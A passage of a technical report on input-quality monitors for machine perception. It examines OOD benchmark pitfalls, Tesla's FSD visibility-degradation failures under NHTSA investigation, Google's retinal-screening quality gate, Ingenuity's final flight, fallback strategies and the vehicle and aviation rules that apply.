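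Despite the proof, the method may need a very large training set. If normal frames vary in d independent ways, over a range R in each, covering them may take very roughly (R/τ)^d training frames. With d = 10 and R ten times the gap τ, that is 10 billion frames, or more than ten years of video at 30 frames a second. Many unfit frames also have no gap around them. Fog, for example, thickens gradually, so every density between clear and opaque can occur.

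### How unrelated datasets flatter a detector

Benchmarks often have a gap between normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A common design takes one collection of images as normal and an unrelated one as OOD, such as animals and vehicles against house numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed partly because benchmarks have favourable properties like this. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable when there is such a gap.

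Two image collections can differ in camera, resolution, compression and typical brightness as well as in content. Suppose a detector measures only image noise, and the OOD collection is three standard deviations noisier than the normal one. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.98, although the detector uses no information about what the images show. If the same detector runs on one car's camera, where obstacles on the road raise the measured noise by 0.2 standard deviations, the AUROC falls to 0.56.

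Drawing normal and OOD frames from the same camera removes this shortcut. If that is impossible, the normal set can include ordinary frames from the second source, as Keser and colleagues did in their tests.

Tuning a detector on one benchmark can also make it worse on others. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated one OOD collection from normal photographs. This improved Mahalanobis distance on that collection but made it worse on others, including photographs of textures and of plants and animals. A detector that leads one benchmark may therefore have settings that suit only that benchmark, so results on OOD collections not used for tuning are more informative.

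Having people choose the OOD images does not establish whether a model will fail on them. One ImageNet benchmark keeps only images that two annotators independently judged to be OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network, and that clearly OOD images may be too easy for the monitor to detect.

Tests based on model errors can also be one-sided. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) describes a detector of out-of-model-scope images and a test set for it. To build the set, the researchers blurred, brightened, rotated or added noise to images until the model misread them. The set leaves out altered images that the model still reads correctly, so it cannot show how often the monitor would reject a snowy road that the model handles well. A fairer test would keep every altered image and mix normal and altered frames in the proportions expected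 on the road.

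## How have input checks performed in the field?

Deployed systems have no labels showing which frames were unfit, so outsiders learn about their input checks mostly from accident investigations and from researchers who watched people use the systems. Three well-documented cases are a warning system in Tesla cars, Google's eye screening in Thailand and the last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity.

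### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained on Twitter that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He thought radar added more error than information.

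A car without radar can't use it to check whether fog has obscured the cameras' view. Tesla developed degradation detection software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as an update.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA initially described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility.

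NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this phase of the investigation on 18 March 2026, describes the defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The count had risen to nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA does not say how many of the nine had no alert and how many had a late one. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

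A late alert can be as useless as no alert. In this example, a car drives towards a cloud of dust at 108 km/h. The durations are assumptions, not Tesla's figures.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dust comes into view, software recognises it | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Software alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver starts to brake | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 4.3 s | 64 m |
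| Total | 8.8 s | 199 m |

If a stopped car is 100 m ahead when the dust first comes into view, a driver who waits for the alert can avoid the car only at speeds up to about 63 km/h. With an instant alert, the limit would be about 86 km/h. Tesla requires its customers to stay attentive, and an attentive driver may see the dust and brake before any alert.

### An update that might have affected three of nine crashes

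The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed.

The estimate that the update would have affected three of the nine crashes is weak evidence in either direction. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have received an earlier alert and still ignored it. The sample is also so small that, even if it were a random sample of such crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 70%. The old software had failed in all nine crashes, so they can't show whether the update raises more false alarms or misses conditions that the old version caught.

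NHTSA opened a second phase, an engineering analysis (EA26002), on the day it closed the first. The opening report, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), goes further than the closing report of the same title by raising concerns about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The investigation grew from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754, and NHTSA added six recent incidents that may be related. The agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

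Tesla has also announced a change to the camera input, saying in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description. If the term means that FSD reads raw sensor values instead of processed images, the change could preserve contrast that tone mapping would otherwise remove. It could not recover detail from saturated pixels, and it would do little about fog or dust, which remove contrast before the light reaches the lens.

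### Crashes that the labels may have hidden

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period, so the count of nine crashes is a minimum.

NHTSA does not explain what was wrong with the labels, but searching crash records by the detection software's own labels can hide its misses. Suppose that 30 crashes happened in glare and the software recognised the glare in 10 of them. If the company searches for crashes that the software labelled "poor visibility", it finds those 10. The search leaves out the other 20, so the software appears to have recognised the glare every time.

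NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash includes crashes in which the car detected poor visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a consumer alleges it, so it can also cover crashes in which the car failed to detect the problem. FSD must have been engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a crash still counts if the driver or the software switched FSD off within those 15 seconds.

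Neither report gives the number of miles driven with FSD in poor visibility or how many times the software gave a correct warning, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate the share of spoiled views that the software misses or compare its record with that of drivers who do not use FSD.

### What the July 2026 letter reveals about the design

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The document is the most detailed public source on how the warning system is built, although it does not include Tesla's answers.

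The letter names two components, a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples of fog, glare or airborne dust, the classification threshold, and ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. These requests suggest that both are trained classifiers that turn a score into a decision. The name "Ranker" might mean that the newer one learned to order images by how badly the view has degraded, but NHTSA does not describe how it works.

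NHTSA also asked for the threshold on the "confidence value" that triggers each alert. It is unclear what produces this value. In another request, NHTSA gives confidence scores and sensor-status monitoring as two examples of how the system might identify an obscured view. If the value comes from a separate network that judges the image, the failsafe is an input monitor. If it comes from the driving network's own detections, it may be high even when the network is wrong about an unfamiliar image. For example, the network might treat a frame in which dust hides the car ahead as an empty road.

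The measurements that NHTSA requested would answer most of the questions that the two March reports leave open:

- the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- the time from the alert until FSD disengages
- for each crash, the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, the number and types of alerts, and the speed at impact
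- the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, correct acceptances and misses for both failsafes
- the miles driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024

The first four intervals matter separately because a delay in each has a different remedy. Slow recognition calls for a better detector or a lower threshold. If recognition is fast but the alert is late, the cause may be a persistence rule. The letter also includes a question about which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

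NHTSA also asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and how each one affected the rate of missed detections. The simplest such change would be a higher threshold, though the letter does not show that Tesla raised it.

NHTSA also asked for all material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The contents are not public, and the title is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. Radar would have helped in at least one way. It can usually detect the vehicle ahead through dust and fog, because the vehicle is a large metal object, so the system could treat it as an alarm when the radar reports a vehicle and the camera does not. Musk's argument has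 some merit here too, because if the radar often reported vehicles that weren't there, most of these alarms would be false.

### A quieter alert

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked what factors led to the change and requested any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to notice that they need to intervene. Electrek (2026), a news site openly critical of Tesla, describes the change as softening the warning drivers get when the system can't see.

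Tesla's reason is not public. One plausible motive is false alarms, since drivers who often hear a chime for no visible reason may learn to ignore it. A quieter alert might therefore be better for minor degradation, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss it. Suppose the software detects 80% of spoiled views in time. If drivers notice 95% of alerts with a chime, they learn of 76% of spoiled views. If they notice 60% of silent alerts, they learn of only 48%. Tests of the detector alone would not show this difference.

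The change came after the fatal crash of November 2023. NHTSA does not give the month of the change, so it is unclear whether Tesla had reported the crash by then.

### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

In its filings, Tesla describes FSD as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which means the driver is responsible for supervising the car. Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the vehicle autonomous. On this view, the main safeguard in fog is a driver who can see it, and the alert is an extra.

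Relying on that safeguard is a problem because a driver can see fog but not that the software has lost track of the car in front. Tesla has also told drivers that poor visibility is no obstacle. NHTSA's letter quotes a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", two of 15 public claims the agency wants Tesla to confirm or correct. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they had to intervene.

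Tesla did not immediately comment on the March upgrade, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, which relays a Reuters report. Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is confidential. The company argued that publishing its answers on reduced visibility would reveal how its technology works and help competitors. One reply has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

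Answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline to 23 September. These eight include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, alert thresholds and false positives. Answers about the time intervals, the datasets behind the two failsafes and the reasons for the quieter alert were still due in August. NHTSA does not appear to have published any answers.

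NHTSA has not yet decided whether the alert system is legally defective. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026 that may have involved FSD, describes the investigation as still under way. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or seeks a recall. That decision does not affect the finding that the system gave late warnings or none in the crashes reviewed, but the finding comes from NHTSA's summary of data that outsiders cannot check.

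### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Unlike Tesla's software, which accepted frames it should have flagged, Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a diabetic eye disease that can cause blindness, flagged photographs it should have accepted. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed the backs of patients' eyes, and the software graded the photographs while the patients were still there. Previously, the photographs went to a specialist, and results could take weeks.

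Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied 11 of these clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The software's quality gate refused to grade photographs that were slightly blurred or had a dark area. Google had made the gate strict to avoid wrong diagnoses. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of the 1,838 photographs that nurses submitted, or 21%.

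Conditions in the clinics explain much of this. A good photograph needs a wide pupil, which requires a dark room, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Retaking a photograph took time and did not always help, because the flash makes the pupil shrink.

The share of patients with a rejected photograph may have been higher than the 21% of photographs rejected. If a result requires a usable photograph of each eye, and rejections were independent, 38% of patients would have had at least one rejected. If both eyes were always rejected together, the figure would be 21%. The true figure is probably in between, because small pupils and bright rooms affect both eyes.

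Patients whose photographs the software could not grade were told to see a specialist at another clinic. For some, this meant a long journey and time off work. This frustrated nurses, particularly when they could read a rejected photograph themselves and saw no sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study, to spare them a needless trip.

Beede and colleagues do not report how many of the 393 rejected photographs the software would have graded correctly, so the number of false rejections in the strict sense is unknown. A blurred photograph may hide early damage that neither the nurse nor the model can see, but rejecting it protects the patient only if they reach the specialist. Testing an input check on stored photographs cannot measure how many patients do. The software also could not tell a poor photograph that the nurse could improve from one that was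 as good as conditions in the room allowed.

### Ingenuity's last flight

On Ingenuity's sixth flight, a timestamp fault misled the navigation software. On its 72nd and last flight, on 18 January 2024, the camera was working and the software received genuine, current pictures, but they showed ground with almost no features to track.

NASA published its findings in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The flight was a short vertical hop to check Ingenuity's systems after it landed early on the previous flight. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after take-off and was on the ground at 32 seconds, when radio contact stopped. NASA restored contact the next day, and later pictures showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

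Engineers had designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat ground covered in pebbles, but its last flight was over steep sand ripples with few distinct features. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. NASA thinks the resulting errors most likely left the helicopter moving sideways too fast when it touched down. It hit the slope of a ripple and tilted abruptly, and the resulting load snapped all four blades. NASA acknowledges that the available data also allow other explanations.

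To measure its own motion, the software has to find the same patch of ground in successive pictures. The error in a patch's measured shift along some direction is roughly

error ≈ √2 × σ / √(Σ g²)

where σ is the noise of a pixel and g is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next in that direction, summed over the patch. Suppose the patch has 100 pixels and the noise is 2 grey levels. Across the crest of a ripple, where brightness changes by 10 levels per pixel, the error is 0.03 pixels. Along the crest, where it changes by only 0.2 levels per pixel, the error is 1.4 pixels, 50 times as large. A pebble has edges in every direction, so it does not have this problem.

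Without reliable pictures, the helicopter had to rely on its inertial measurements, whose errors add up. A one-degree error in its tilt estimate would make it count about 0.065 m/s² of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration. Over the last 12 seconds of the flight, this alone would throw off its speed estimate by 0.8 m/s.

The checks described earlier would probably have passed these frames or flagged them for the wrong reason, because each frame was new, had normal noise and came through a clear lens. A sharpness or edge count would have been low. A dirt monitor should ignore that, since smooth sand is a harmless cause, but for navigation it is a correct alarm. A coverage check might have flagged the ripples as unlike the pebbly ground of the early flights, although Ingenuity had by then flown over varied terrain, on far more than the five flights NASA originally planned. The most direct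 way to test whether a frame contains what navigation needs is to count the features the software can track and estimate the error they allow.

### Which errors leave a record

Google could count its 393 rejections after six months because the software processed every photograph and refused some of them. A rejection leaves a record and usually annoys the user, so designers soon hear if a check is too strict. Missed alarms leave much less evidence. The nine that NHTSA identified came to light because cars crashed, and a Tesla that drove through glare without a warning and met no obstacle does not appear in its reports. Developers who adjust a threshold in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, which pushes them towards a monitor that misses more. To correct for this, they have to look for misses deliberately, for example by having people review a random sample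 of the frames that the monitor accepted. Even that review would have passed Ingenuity's pictures if the reviewers checked only whether the camera was working.

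## What should follow when a frame is rejected, and what do the rules require?

In the Thai clinics, rejecting a photograph protected patients only if they then reached a specialist. A car that rejects a frame has a similar problem, because it is still moving and needs something to act on. Hodge and colleagues say the deployment plan should specify the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause.

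### Six responses, from cheapest to most drastic

The cheapest response is to skip the frame and carry on from the last good estimate. The software keeps a list of nearby road users and moves each one forward at its last known speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car drives 1 metre on this prediction if it skips one frame, and 30 metres if it holds the estimate for a second. The prediction fails when someone changes speed. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², its predicted position is wrong by ½ × 7 × t² metres after t seconds:

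| Time without a usable frame | Distance driven at 30 m/s | Error in the position of the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 s (one frame) | 1 m | less than 1 cm |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 0.9 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 14 m |

If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if it starts braking within gap ÷ speed seconds of the one in front. At 30 metres per second, a 60-metre gap allows 2 seconds, which must also cover the reaction time of the software and brakes. A 30-metre gap allows only 1 second, so holding the last estimate for that long uses up the whole allowance. Skipping frames is therefore safe for a fraction of a second in steady traffic, but it gives no protection against a pedestrian who steps out in that time, because the held estimate doesn't include them.

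When the software falls back on its last good estimate, it should use the one from before the first flagged frame. If a persistence rule waits for five flagged frames before it raises an alarm, the software has already used several suspect frames by then, so it has to store a short history of estimates.

Masking the bad region keeps the rest of the frame. This is safe if the planning software treats the masked area as unknown rather than empty, and if the area hides nothing the car needs to detect. In an image 1280 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees, one 64-pixel tile spans about 6 degrees. That is about 2 metres across at a distance of 20 metres and 5 metres across at 50, so a single muddy tile can hide a pedestrian or a car. The perception model also has to work on masked images, since a black rectangle may be as unfamiliar to it as the mud was.

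Relying on another sensor works if that sensor covers the same area, does not fail for the same reason and gives enough detail for the task. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this response directly by driving a robot through a smoke-filled tunnel. Its monitor switched it from lidar to radar without human help, in one smoke run well before the lidar scans stopped. But the experiment had only two runs without smoke, too few to establish how often the monitor would switch needlessly. Even if it made no needless switches in those two runs, the result would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a needless switch in three clear runs out of four. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20 at the same level takes 59 clear runs without a needless switch.

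Slowing down is safe if the car can then stop within the distance it can still see. For a visible distance d, a reaction time t and a braking rate a, the highest safe speed v satisfies

d = v × t + v² / 2a

With d = 50 metres, t = 1.5 seconds and a = 7 m/s², v is about 65 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it is 54 km/h. The car also has to start slowing early, partly to give drivers behind time to react. Slowing from 108 to 65 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 6 seconds and 144 metres, so a car that begins at the edge of a fog bank is driving too fast for what it can see for most of that distance.

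Handing over to a person requires someone who is available, understands what has gone wrong and has enough time. In the Tesla crashes, the alerts came too late to give drivers that time. If a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, a car travelling at 30 m/s has to drive itself for another 300 metres. A handover is therefore a poor response to sudden blindness unless another sensor can guide the car until the driver takes over.

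Stopping is the most drastic response, and a car still needs perception while it brakes. From 30 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 113 metres. The car needs a reliable picture of the road over that distance, a place to stop where it will not be a hazard, and enough room behind it. Some machines cannot stop at all. An aircraft on approach can abandon the landing and climb away, but a helicopter like Ingenuity has to land somewhere, and it may need its camera to do so.

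### When rejecting a frame does more harm than using it

Suppose the model misreads a flagged frame with probability p, and that the fallback would prevent the resulting harm. Rejecting the frame is then worthwhile only if

p × cost of acting on a misread frame > cost of the fallback

A fallback can itself cause accidents. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes an investigation that the US road safety agency opened in 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks. The agency had 18 complaints of trucks braking automatically with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Nothing indicates that an input monitor caused these braking system errors, but a monitor that stops a truck for no reason would create the same danger.

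The probability p can be very small. In the earlier example with one unfit frame in 10,000, only 1 flag in 530 was correct. Stopping at every flag would be justified only if missing an unfit frame were about 530 times as bad as a needless stop. Skipping a frame does almost no harm, so it can be a sensible response to the same flag. A more disruptive response needs stronger evidence, such as an alarm that combines many frames.

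Yang and colleagues' tests of a lidar-steered model car illustrate the trade-off between avoiding crashes and stopping needlessly. They measured alarms but did not use them to stop the car, so the following estimates assume that each alarm would have stopped it in time and that no run had more than one alarm. With the strict setting, the car would have avoided about 41 of 55 crashes and stopped needlessly in about 9 of the 181 runs without a crash (5%). With the sensitive setting, it would have avoided about 50 crashes and stopped needlessly in about 35 runs (19%). The sensitive setting therefore avoids 9 more crashes but adds 26 needless stops, which is worthwhile if a crash is more than about three times as bad as a needless stop. That is probably true for a model car on an empty track. On a busy motorway, a needless stop can cause a crash, so the strict setting might be better.

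Rejecting a frame also discards any useful information left in it. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog with 100 metres of visibility, a detector trained only on clear images kept about two thirds of its clear-air score, so it still found many of the vehicles. A better rule is to let a flagged frame add obstacles to the software's list but never remove any, because a detector can miss obstacles in fog, but a pedestrian it does mark may well be there. This rule causes some needless braking, because fog and glare can also produce false detections.

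### Why a yes or no is too little

The safe speed in fog depends on how far the car can see, and a yes-or-no flag does not give that distance. On a dry road, an estimated visibility of 50 metres supports a limit of 65 km/h, while an estimate of 20 metres supports 33 km/h. With only a flag, engineers have to choose one speed for both cases, and it will be too fast at 20 metres or needlessly slow at 50.

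A flag that flickers near its threshold can also make the distance estimate jump. Suppose the camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres with a standard error of 1 metre, and the radar puts it at 46 metres with a standard error of 2. Each reading is usually weighted by 1/error², which gives a combined estimate of 41.2 metres. If the monitor rejects the next camera frame, the estimate jumps to the radar's 46 metres. The car ahead appears to have moved 4.8 metres in 33 milliseconds, or more than 140 m/s. If the monitor instead raises the camera's standard error step by step as the view gets worse, the camera's weight shrinks gradually. At an error of 4 metres, the camera still contributes, and the combined estimate is 44.8 metres.

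Some decisions remain all-or-nothing, such as whether to call the driver, and using two thresholds helps with these. The system might enter a slower mode when the score rises above 0.6 and leave it only when the score falls below 0.4, so a score that wavers around 0.5 does not switch it back and forth.

However, the score has to track how bad the conditions are. Density and reconstruction scores can look more normal as fog thickens, so a controller that slows in proportion to either could speed up in the worst conditions. Visible distance, the share of soiled tiles and the age of the frame are safer choices because each has a direct meaning. For a learned score, engineers can group test frames by score and measure the model's error rate in each group. They then know what error rate a score of 0.7 implies, but they need to update the figures whenever they retrain the model.

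The right response also depends on why the frame was rejected. A restart may fix a frozen camera and a washer can clean a muddy lens, but neither helps in fog. If the monitor outputs only a number, the rest of the system can't tell which response to choose.

### What the rules put numbers on

The US standard for automatic braking and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping set numerical requirements for how a vehicle must behave. Neither specifies what share of unfit frames a monitor must catch. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the European aviation guidance require manufacturers to look for weaknesses and monitor conditions, but leave them to propose and justify the acceptable error rates.

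### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) covers automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the system to "continuously detect system malfunctions, including performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions". The system must light a dashboard warning if it detects a malfunction or reduces its own performance below the required level. The standard does not require the car to slow down, because the driver is still in charge and the braking system is a backup.

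The standard's figures concern braking. In the tests, the car must avoid a stationary car at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h without help from the driver. When nothing is in the way, for example when the car drives over a steel plate covering roadworks, it must not brake more than 0.25 g harder than the driver does. The requirements do not define how much of a sensor must be covered before the warning light comes on, how quickly the light must come on, or how often it may come on by mistake.

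The test conditions also leave out most of the problems an input monitor is meant to detect. Testers must clean the sensors first, avoid rain, fog and smoke, and not drive towards or away from a low sun, and they do not test while the warning light is on. A car could therefore pass every braking test with a monitor that never notices mud. Its manufacturer would still be breaking the rule, but these tests would not reveal it. A monitor that misses fog may not break the rule, since it is debatable whether fog in front of a clean lens counts as a "sensor obstruction".

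Manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal on 24 November 2026 to delay this to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Despite the headline, the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule. The agency argues that the technology has progressed more slowly than expected and that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light.

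The same proposal would fill part of the gap by adding procedures to verify that the system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. According to *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), on the Russian motoring site 110km.ru, the warning light would have to come on within 15 seconds of the car starting or of a malfunction during driving. A car at 30 m/s travels 450 metres in that time. This delay might be acceptable for a camera that has failed permanently, but it is far too long for glare.

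A court challenge could also change the standard. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that in January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The court put the case on hold the following month.

### UN Regulation 157 and the new rules for driverless vehicles

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads while the driver does something else. A later amendment raised its original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The regulation requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. Its examples are preventing the system from switching on, handing control back to the driver, and slowing down. The manufacturer describes its strategies and the approval authority assesses them.

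Regulation 157 is more specific about what happens next. A system limited to 60 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down in its lane and normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may not start until 10 seconds after the request, except in a severe failure, when it may start at once. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. The range requirement applies to working sensors, and the regulation does not set a rate at which the system must recognise that they have stopped working well.

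The regulation is still changing. A Council of the EU document lists it among those that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible, might modify at its June 2026 meeting.

At that meeting, on 24 June, the World Forum adopted a regulation for vehicles that drive without a human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles. UN regulations take effect only after a six-month notification period, so this one could not apply before late December 2026.

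It takes a different approach from Regulation 157. A manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case showing that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. A monitor's detection rate would be part of the manufacturer's evidence. The fallback rules were among the last parts to be settled. GlobalAutoRegs records that the final version of June changed them and the data-recording specifications.

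GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel global technical regulation that countries adopt through their own national rules. The regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment. Reporting matters for input monitors because missed alarms rarely leave a record.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published in 2022, complements ISO 26262 by covering systems that work as designed but still fall short. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as a low sun that hides a pedestrian, and estimate the risk each one creates. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict where or when it works, or hand control to the driver. They then test until they reach a validation target. The standard sets no universal target, so two manufacturers can both follow it and miss glare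 at quite different rates.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same approach to components that use machine learning. It covers the choice of training data, the safety argument and the monitoring of the component in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and has to review after three years. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a required detection rate either. To decide whether catching 95% of foggy frames is enough, an engineer has to consider the vehicle's own hazards, including what the fallback can do about the other 5%.

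### The European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to prescribing an input monitor like those in this report. According to Dario and colleagues, it defines an ODD for the machine-learning component itself. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational boundaries, in both range and distribution, and to indicate deviations to users. A simple limit can check a range, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway, but checking a distribution requires a density score or a coverage check. The concept paper sets no false-alarm or detection rate.

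The concept paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist or work with a human. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

The boundaries of an ODD are hard to write down. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can define an ODD for the whole aircraft, by position, speed and weather, or for the component, by properties of the image, and that the two boundaries do not always match. An approach at the permitted distance and angle can still produce an image unlike any in the training data, for instance when the sun reflects off a wet runway. A monitor could therefore confirm that the aircraft is within its ODD while the network receives a frame it cannot interpret. Developers also often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, which makes it hard to specify every condition in which the network will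 work.
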